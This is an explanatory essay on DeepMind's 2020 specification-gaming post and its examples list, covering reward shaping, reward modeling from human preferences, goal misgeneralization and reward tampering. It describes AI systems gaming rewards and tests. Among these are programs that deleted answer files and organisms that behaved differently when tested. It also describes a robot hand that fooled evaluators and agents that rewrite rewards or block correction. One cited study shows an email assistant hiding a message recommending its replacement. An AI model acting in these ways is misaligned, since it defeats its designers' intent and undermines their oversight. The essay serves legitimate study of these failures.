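# "Specification Gaming: The Flip Side of AI Ingenuity" (2020), the DeepMind post by Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and colleagues

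## The post, its authors and its list of examples

Specification gaming is behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." Krakovna, Uesato and seven colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, gave this definition in *Specification gaming*, a short post published on April 21, 2020. They introduce the idea with two examples. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to metal too. A student whose teacher rewards good homework copies a classmate's answers and gets the reward without learning the material.

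In the Midas story, the king words his own wish badly and gets it, so nobody games anything. The homework case is closer to what happens with AI, because one party writes the rule and another finds a way around it. But unlike the student, who knows what the teacher meant, most of the AI systems in the post had no way of knowing what anyone meant.

Victoria Krakovna is the first author, followed by Jonathan Uesato, Vladimir Mikulik, Matthew Rahtz, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Zac Kenton, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. They do not say who wrote which part, so the post's claims belong to the group. Filan says in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that Leike worked at DeepMind for four years on learning rewards from human feedback before moving to OpenAI in early 2021. Leike now works at Anthropic.

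Most of the post concerns reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, and receives a number, called a reward, in response to what it does. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

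Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a household robot as their example in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior that Krakovna co-wrote. The robot gets a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. If the designer wants a clean house and rewards the robot for leaving as little visible clutter as possible, the robot can score well by putting everything where it belongs or by shoving everything under the table, which is probably faster. Training uses only the score, so it doesn't favor putting things where they belong.

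### How the list grew

The post builds on a list that Krakovna had started two years earlier. In early 2018, examples of specification gaming were scattered across several places. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the machine learning researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan kept collections. Joel Lehman and colleagues had just gathered stories from artificial evolution, a field in which programs or simulated creatures mutate and the best-scoring ones reproduce. Until then, researchers in the field had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth. In her April 2 blog post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged these collections into one spreadsheet with a common format and linked to a form through which anyone could submit more.

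The spreadsheet began with 30 examples. People had submitted 20 more through the form by the time Krakovna later reviewed the project, and the 2020 post puts the total at around 60. An undated copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. It credits one entry to Rahtz, one to Kumar and five to Leike, all of whom co-wrote the post.

The latest count comes from a third-party copy with 69 entries, the newest of them from 2023. The copy is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the name of a different problem, in which a system trained with a correct reward pursues the wrong goal in new situations. DeepMind (2022) opened a separate spreadsheet for examples of that problem. There seems to be no official total. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* describes the list as having "hundreds of examples," but neither copy has that many. *Deep Reinforcement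 Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, correctly gives the number as "dozens."

Krakovna estimated in her review that creating and maintaining the list had taken her about ten hours. She gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarized the examples. She herself put entries into the common format, tightened the summaries and decided which examples qualified.

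That last job involves judgment. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she grants that the term is "a somewhat vague category" and asks for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions." A merely surprising solution does not qualify either. Some entries are borderline. In one, from Ecarlat and colleagues (2015), researchers disabled the gripper on a robot arm, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. This was a hack if the researchers wanted to see the arm manage without the gripper, but a legitimate solution if they were only simulating a broken part.

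The test is also hard to apply to the later additions, for a different reason. The 69-entry copy includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening to blackmail a user, and lists the misspecified goal as outputting the most likely next word. Microsoft certainly didn't want the chatbot to make threats, but it is hard to see a threat as a clever way to score well at predicting words. It looks more like an ordinary failure that people found alarming.

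A commenter on Krakovna's blog objected that the words "gaming" and "hack" suggest that the system knows what the user intends and decides to violate it. They do, but the definition doesn't require this, since it refers only to the objective, the behavior and the outcome, and many of the entries on the list come from evolutionary algorithms that had no representation of a user.

### Some of the entries

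One of the oldest examples comes from Karl Sims, who reported in 1994 on evolving simulated creatures for speed, measured as the horizontal velocity of their center of mass. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because a tall body moves fast while it falls. More than twenty years later, David Ha let a reinforcement learning agent modify its own body, and it developed extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Dharna and colleagues take the recurrence as evidence that the problem is not specific to any one training method. This seems right, because the two methods have little in common except a score that can be met by falling over.

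Westley Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) supplies two entries about GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by an evolutionary search over changes to the code. In one, the test checked whether a sorting program's output was sorted. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's repair deleted the file and had the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference.

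A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backward because it has no bumpers on the back.

Language models were already on the list by the early 2020s. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding mistake that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed a model toward the text people liked least. The mistake also reversed a second term, which governs how far the model's writing may drift from natural language, so the model produced obscenities in fluent English instead of the gibberish that would normally have resulted.

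The richest entry is about digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The list cites a 2001 paper by Claus Wilke and colleagues as the source. A researcher wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs peculiar to the test environment. The researcher then randomized the inputs. In response, the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying, so some fast ones passed the test by luck.

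### What a list of this kind can prove

Krakovna argues for collecting many cases because people respond to a single one by suggesting a fix. Told about the Roomba, for example, they suggest putting a bumper on the back. Every loophole has an obvious fix once somebody has pointed it out, but in her view, fifty loopholes make it much harder to believe that fixing them one at a time will scale. She used the list in conversation to give people a feel for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

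The argument is persuasive, but most of the entries can't be used to test it. They come from dozens of separate projects and usually record only the exploit, not whether the obvious fix worked. The digital organisms are an exception, and they support Krakovna. A case in Dharna and colleagues points the other way, because one patch was enough. A DeepMind team trained a controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor, and it kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a dangerous mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

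The length of the list does suggest that loopholes are hard to foresee. The designers were often experts, yet they failed to anticipate loopholes that anybody can understand afterward. Someone writing a new reward function can read all 69 entries and still not know which mistake the new function contains. Despite the reactor, Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that retraining a system after each discovered exploit cannot reliably protect against exploits nobody has foreseen.

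The list also let readers check the stories. For decades, people in AI have repeated a cautionary tale about an army neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The versions contradict one another, and nobody has produced a definitive source. Krakovna's entries name whoever reported the behavior and usually link to the report. One LessWrong reader said the main benefit was that people could now give an example in an argument about AI risk and be sure that it had happened.

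The reports vary in quality. Some are papers in scientific journals, but the Roomba story is a tweet, and an entry about an image classifier that inferred labels from where files sat on a hard drive is based on a comment on the forum Hacker News. In one Atari game, an agent made a key reappear through what looked like a flaw in the emulator, but according to the list, this may be an intentional feature of the game.

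A more serious limit is that the list can't show how often specification gaming happens. People submit cases because they are funny or alarming, and don't report the agents that behaved as intended. The entries do show that specification gaming has happened in many kinds of system over several decades. They can't reveal a trend, though, since a year with many entries may only be a year in which many people were looking.

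Measuring how often a model games its specification requires running the same task many times. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for language models in eight settings. In one, the model works as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. A colleague's message recommends that the user switch to a better email assistant. In the comparison condition, the colleague instead recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, which doesn't threaten the model's own position. The gaming rate is how often the model hides the first message minus how often it hides the second. An anecdote lacks this comparison. A story about an assistant that hid a rival's advertisement would be a good candidate for the list, but it wouldn't show whether that assistant hides a lot of email anyway.

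### Whom the post was for

Krakovna and colleagues review possible causes of specification gaming, share examples and argue for more work on principled ways to overcome it. They wanted the framing to make sense to reinforcement learning researchers as well as to people who work on AI safety. They thank two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvari, for feedback.

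Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write, were friendly and slightly puzzled. One found most of the content obvious and guessed that others there would too, but thought the post would be excellent for an undergraduate class that had never heard of Goodhart's law. They also asked why the authors had divided the problem into these particular challenges and not others. Krakovna replied that the post was an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning, and was not meant to offer new concepts or a principled breakdown of the problem.

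Another reader doubted that the post would influence even that audience. He pointed out that a researcher who designs learning algorithms could conclude that specification gaming was somebody else's problem, because the post treats exploiting a loophole as a legitimate success when the only aim is to test an algorithm. Participants in a discussion at an online workshop settled on one piece of practical advice for such researchers, which was to talk to safety specialists before deploying a system in the real world. Krakovna agreed that the call to action could have been clearer. For the time being, she wanted researchers to be aware of the problem and, if they were ever in a position to deploy an advanced system, to look for general solutions before trying ad hoc ones.

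## What specification gaming is and how reward functions go wrong

To call a behavior specification gaming, someone has to compare the literal specification with the outcome the designer intended. The specification is written down, usually as code that computes a reward. The intended outcome is in the designer's head, and nobody has written it down completely. If someone had, the designer could have used it as the reward.

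*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made the comparison between reward and intent exact by writing both down as functions. In its environments, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent trains on a reward function R, while a second function, R*, which the agent never sees, scores what the designer wants. The paper calls it a robustness problem if R and R* are identical and the agent still does badly, and a specification problem if the two functions differ. Specification gaming then means scoring high on R and low on R*. Four of the paper's eight authors later co-wrote the DeepMind post.

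One environment is a small boat race. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R* measures how far around the track it has gone. But an agent that steps back and forth on a single arrow tile gets as many points as one that sails laps. The team trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth even though this scored no higher than racing.

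In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them and gets a reward for each tomato that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket.

Leike and colleagues think specification problems probably deserve priority over robustness problems. An agent that copes badly with change loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but it has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

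Outside toy environments, neither the designer nor the agent can compute R*, so in practice someone has to look at the behavior and judge it. There is also little hope of writing an R close enough to R* to be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the score on one while lowering it on the other. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, this is possible only if one of the functions is constant or, trivially, if both rank every policy the same way. So almost any gap between R and R* allows some change of policy that raises the score on R and lowers it on R*, though training may not lead to it.

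### When a loophole counts as a success

Krakovna and colleagues look at specification gaming from two perspectives. Someone developing learning algorithms wants an agent that achieves whatever objective it is given, and Atari games test this ability. An agent that wins a game through a loophole passes that test, but it fails from the perspective of someone who wants the task done as intended.

These perspectives are harder to keep apart than the post suggests. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, the boat-racing video game that inspired the gridworld. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent succeeded at scoring points,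 but OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark to measure how well algorithms play racing games, and the score turned out not to measure racing. So even someone who only tests algorithms has to care about loopholes if the test is supposed to measure a particular skill.

The post also arranges surprising solutions along a spectrum by how correct the specification is. A robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it sits at the bad end. The good end is illustrated by Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Go is an easy case, because the rules define winning and the designers wanted nothing else. Krakovna and colleagues admit they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones across the spectrum as a whole.

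Leike and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with the tomatoes. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant. Both make all the tomatoes look watered, and the reward measures only how they look. A person could tell the two apart by touching the soil. But inspecting the result wouldn't show whether the robot arm cheated when it forced its disabled gripper open. To find out, a person would have to ask the researchers what they had wanted, and the researchers might not have decided.

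### Reward shaping and the boat

Learning from a reward that comes only at the end of a task is slow, because an agent that starts out acting at random may never reach the end. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps, but an agent may be able to collect them over and over. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

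Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which payments are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, add this to the task reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent receives extra reward for moving to a state of higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves the state.

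This is safe because most of the discounted payments cancel when they are summed over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The payment for the first move is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The payment for the second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Every later move cancels a term in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the sum is the discounted potential of the final state minus Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) no matter what the agent did in between. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total from a given start by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

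In an invented race, a boat has time either to finish, for 100 points, or to circle four times past three blocks worth 10 points each. Circling earns 120 points, so the best policy is never to finish. Suppose we replace the block points with rewards based on potentials, giving three places on the loop potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and the start and finish a potential of 0. Without discounting, the boat earns 10 points for moving from 0 to 10, earns another 10 for moving from 10 to 20, and loses 20 for returning to 0. Each lap therefore adds nothing to the score, and finishing is the best policy again. A lap also adds nothing with discounting. With γ = 0.9, for example, the three discounted rewards in the first lap are 9, 7.2 and −16.2, which sum to zero.

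*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the potential at the end matters. The rule subtracts each potential on the next move, but no move follows the last state. If time ran out while the boat was at the place with potential 20, it would keep 20 unearned points unless the designer had set the final potential to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change of this kind, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy earn the most reward.

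Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the rule with CoastRunners. They write that a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track changed the agent's best policy from racing to going in circles. By OpenAI's account, however, the game itself awarded points for hitting targets and didn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score rather than adding target points to a reward for finishing, because it assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

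The points in CoastRunners can still loosely be called shaping, because the targets lay along the route. Leike and colleagues likewise note that the reward in their gridworld version is not potential-based. But calling the points shaping suggests that they should have been made potential-based, when the boat actually needed a reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under an existing reward, and CoastRunners had no other reward. If OpenAI had made the target points potential-based, every route would have earned the same total reward, and the boat would have had no reason to go anywhere.

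Language models provide a better example of reward shaping that failed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on math problems with a reward for a correct final answer. They then added a reward for each reasoning step, based on a second model's estimate of whether the step was correct. The model learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and got fewer answers right than a model trained on final answers alone. One of their two proposed remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Most terms then cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so padding no longer raises the total without limit.

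### The flipped Lego brick

The second cause the post gives is an incomplete description of the desired outcome. In its example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the agent flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues propose also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick.

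A reader on LessWrong asked why the agent hadn't put the red brick upside down on the blue one, where its bottom face would have been higher. Krakovna answered that the agent got a fixed shaping reward for grasping the brick once the bottom face was more than 3 centimeters up, so going higher didn't increase the reward. Flipping the brick was the easy way to get it. She made a note to correct the post, but DeepMind's page still has the original wording.

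Popov, Heess and colleagues ran the experiment, and their account in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) supports her correction. They gave the agent a reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it. They report that the agent flipped the brick because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on it.

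So the reward for the final outcome required stacking, and the mistake was in the reward for an intermediate step. That makes the brick a better example of bad reward shaping than the boat. The post's extra criteria would have prevented the flip, but so would measuring the brick's height from the right point.

Flipping the brick may not have been the highest-scoring behavior available to the agent. The agent could collect a reward at each of the 150 steps in an episode. At the published values, a flipped brick would earn at most 37.5 points, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks averaged over 100. The team may have been using other values when the flip occurred. If not, the agent learned an easier behavior that scored much lower than stacking.

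Popov and colleagues saw other failures while designing these rewards. One agent learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Another held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. These failures fit the warning in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

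The team had a good reason to risk shaping the reward, since an agent rewarded only for stacking made no progress on the full task. But they also found that the stacking reward was enough without shaping when they started episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller, so that some began close to success.

### False assumptions about the environment

A designer can also choose a sensible reward but be wrong about the agent's environment. In a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. On real ground, friction would presumably have made sliding a poor way to move.

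Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to agents in the real world because the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world worked, which the agent exploited, rather than the bug itself. Similarly, the designer of a system that optimizes road traffic might assume that the traffic-routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent might find some. Most likely, the designer would make this assumption without ever having considered the question.

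The traffic system is hypothetical, but Krakovna and colleagues' list includes a real case outside any physics simulator. GenProg deleted the file of correct answers, exploiting the programmers' assumption, probably an unconscious one, that the file would still be there when the test ran.

One LessWrong reader asked why false assumptions are a separate problem, since a reward that fully captured the intended task would seem to leave nothing to solve. Krakovna replied that capturing the task is part of designing a specification, while assumptions about the environment are part of implementing it. For example, even a perfect concept of walking has to run on some physics engine. She also classed reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward itself, as an implementation problem.

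### Whether the algorithm is at fault

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm." This is convincing for the boat, where the algorithm was meant to find a high score and did. The explanation is less clear for the brick, because an algorithm that explored better might have discovered that stacking earned a higher reward.

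Part of the claim's strength also comes from the post's broad definition of "task specification", which covers the reward function, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. These make up most of what a designer supplies apart from the algorithm, so when something goes wrong, few other causes are possible.

Goal misgeneralization looks like a counterexample, because the system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and did far worse than if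 it had moved at random, although it could observe the rewards it was losing.

This can also happen without reinforcement learning. The same team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked what 6 was before answering.

Four of the seven authors had also written the 2020 post, and they don't present the new work as a retraction. They write that the feedback is incorrect in specification gaming, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct but fits more than one goal, and the system learns one that the designers didn't intend. The two can usually be distinguished by whether the system is gaining reward when it fails. The boat in the lagoon was gaining reward, but the agent following the misleading bot was losing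 it and so wasn't satisfying even the literal specification. Goal misgeneralization therefore limits the post's claim without refuting it, because a correct reward rules out specification gaming but the system may still learn the wrong goal. Both faults can also occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

The boundary between misspecification and failure to generalize is less clear if the training environment counts as part of the specification, as it does in the post. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. In longer episodes, it kept gathering protective shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed this. If the short episodes could be said to misspecify the task, nearly every failure to generalize would count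 as misspecification, and calling it that would explain very little.

Some cases are impossible to classify without knowing what happened in training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. If the people rating its answers had seldom seen such questions, the model may have misgeneralized from harmless ones. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this, which would mean the feedback was wrong. One InstructGPT researcher guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

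The post's claim that algorithms aren't at fault may also lead the people who design them to conclude that the problem isn't theirs, as the LessWrong commenter Koen worried. Krakovna's reply to him didn't ask designers to make different algorithms.

Leike and colleagues had asked for that three years earlier. They agreed that failing on a function the agents had no access to wasn't a flaw in A2C and Rainbow, but they wanted agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter, and they pointed to early attempts. In one, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and asks a person when the intention is unclear. In another, the agent chooses at random among options that are good enough, which limits the damage if the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of states. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether agents could correct a designer's false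 assumptions instead of gaming them, which is a question for the algorithm researchers Koen thought the post had left out.

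## Learning rewards from people, and agents that tamper with rewards

A designer who can't write a reward without loopholes can instead train a model to predict people's judgments and use its predictions as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues consider this approach because judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. For example, anyone watching the robot arm flip the Lego brick could see that it hadn't stacked anything, even if they would have made the same mistake when writing the reward function.

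### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this idea to work on video games and simulated robots. Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and says which clip is better or that they are equally good. The system discards pairs the person can't compare. The third process trains the reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward for each step, to agree with the comparisons collected so far.

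The person never gives a number, so the method needs a formula that connects choices with rewards. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip 1 and clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Sums of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

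Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the clip with the higher sum and 1.31 if they pick the other one. Reducing these penalties over thousands of comparisons raises the predicted reward for behavior people choose and lowers it for behavior they reject. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can't distort the model too much.

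With 700 comparisons from people, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. The results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

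### Leike's research direction

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed extending this method to tasks far more complex than games. In their approach, the reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it. This separation means that when an agent misbehaves, researchers can check whether the reward model scored the bad behavior highly or the agent failed to find behavior that scored better.

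They rest the approach on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They compare this to mathematical puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. They concede that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as giving it, but they think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

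The paper lists five challenges:

- People may not be able to provide enough feedback.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those it learned from.
- The agent may exploit loopholes in the process that determines its reward, which they call reward hacking.
- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.
- The agent may not learn the intended behavior even if the reward is right.

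Leike and colleagues think loopholes in the reward model are "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling." A better reward model would remove them in principle, but it was an open question whether anyone could make one good enough in practice. They say that success is not guaranteed and that the paper is not a plan for achieving alignment.

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate without help. People train an agent on a simpler task and then use it to help them judge the next agent. Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistant agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant's task is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary reward modeling.

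The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the dialogue, for example, the novelist can earn a high reward even when the dialogue is bad. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether small mistakes by one generation of assistants lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the errors stay bounded, the agents could be trustworthy at every level of the chain.

### Gaming a learned reward

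The 2017 collaboration had already found that people could be tricked into rewarding the wrong behavior. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered in front of it, blocking the camera's view. On screen this looked like a successful grasp, and the evaluators approved. The agent had tried many movements, people preferred the ones that looked like grasping, and training made those more frequent. The agent didn't need any idea of deceiving people for this to happen. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

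A learned reward can also fail when every human judgment is correct. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, starting them off with recordings of an expert player. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, they found behavior that the reward model scored very highly while their actual game scores collapsed.

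The likely reason is that the frozen model had learned from clips of a different agent. Its predictions were unreliable when the new agent tried things those clips didn't cover, and training favored whatever behavior the model overrated.

Continuing feedback helps because it covers new behavior as the agent learns it. Once the agent begins to exploit an error, evaluators see clips of the exploit in the pairs they compare and mark them as worse, and the predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped, though scores sometimes dropped temporarily even when it continued. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

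However, a program supplied most of the comparisons in the Atari experiments, including those in the Pong test. It chose whichever clip had earned more points in the game, so its choices didn't depend on how the clips looked. The experiments therefore show that continuing feedback can correct a reward model's bad predictions when the feedback is accurate, but not that it can correct the evaluators' mistakes. If OpenAI had only collected more comparisons from the same camera angle, the new data would have reinforced the reward model's high rating of hovering.

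Feedback from real people did cause problems in some of these games. The contractors who compared clips for Ibarz and colleagues tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have hoped to encourage exploration, but they created "reward pits" in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized dying, although the game's score does not.

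Feedback on what an agent has done also comes too late to prevent outcomes that must never happen. Leike and colleagues suggest asking people about hypothetical situations before the agent encounters them. They admit that generating realistic videos of these situations might be very difficult, and propose describing them in ordinary language instead.

### Reward tampering

In all these cases, the agent exploited a reward without changing the process that produced it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume an agent can't affect its own task specification. This is reasonable for an agent confined to a simulation. In the real world, though, a reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, and an agent may be able to change either. Krakovna and colleagues call such changes reward tampering.

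In one of the post's two cases, the hypothetical traffic system could satisfy its users by giving them good directions or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both would earn a high reward, but nudging does so by changing the preferences the system is supposed to serve. In the other, more extreme case, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value.

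Nudging is the harder case to recognize, because useful advice also changes what people want. It may also be the more familiar case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content, they already tamper with their rewards.

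According to Everitt and colleagues, including Krakovna, an agent has an incentive to tamper with its rewards if it can do so and would receive more reward as a result. A more accurate reward function doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent could still gain by replacing the function.

One remedy they study changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose an agent can either bring three diamonds to a goal, for a reward of 3, or rewrite its reward function so that it always returns 100. An agent that predicts its future reward will choose to rewrite the function. If the agent instead predicts the resulting state of the world and scores it with its current reward function, the rewriting plan gets 0 because no diamonds reach the goal, so the agent fetches the diamonds.

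However, an agent that judges the future by its present reward function may also have a reason to stop people from correcting that function. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too. Protecting the function also doesn't protect the information it receives. An agent could leave the code alone and feed the function false observations, much as the bucket did in the tomato gridworld, and the paper proposes separate design principles to prevent this.

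### Design, implementation and the Qbert bug

Krakovna separates gaming from tampering by where the mistake lies. She says an agent games the design if the reward function measures the wrong thing, as the score did in the boat race. She classes it as tampering when the agent games the implementation, because the designer implemented a good reward function incorrectly or left it within the agent's reach. Her example is an agent that played Qbert, an Atari game about jumping between platforms.

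In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained the agent with a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. It completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points. The trick was unreliable, and the same agent scored low in 22 of 30 test runs.

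The same algorithm found another exploit in Qbert. An agent waited for an enemy to approach, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain a new one, so it could repeat the maneuver over and over. The game seems to have awarded those points as its programmers intended, so this exploit belongs in the same category as the boat example.

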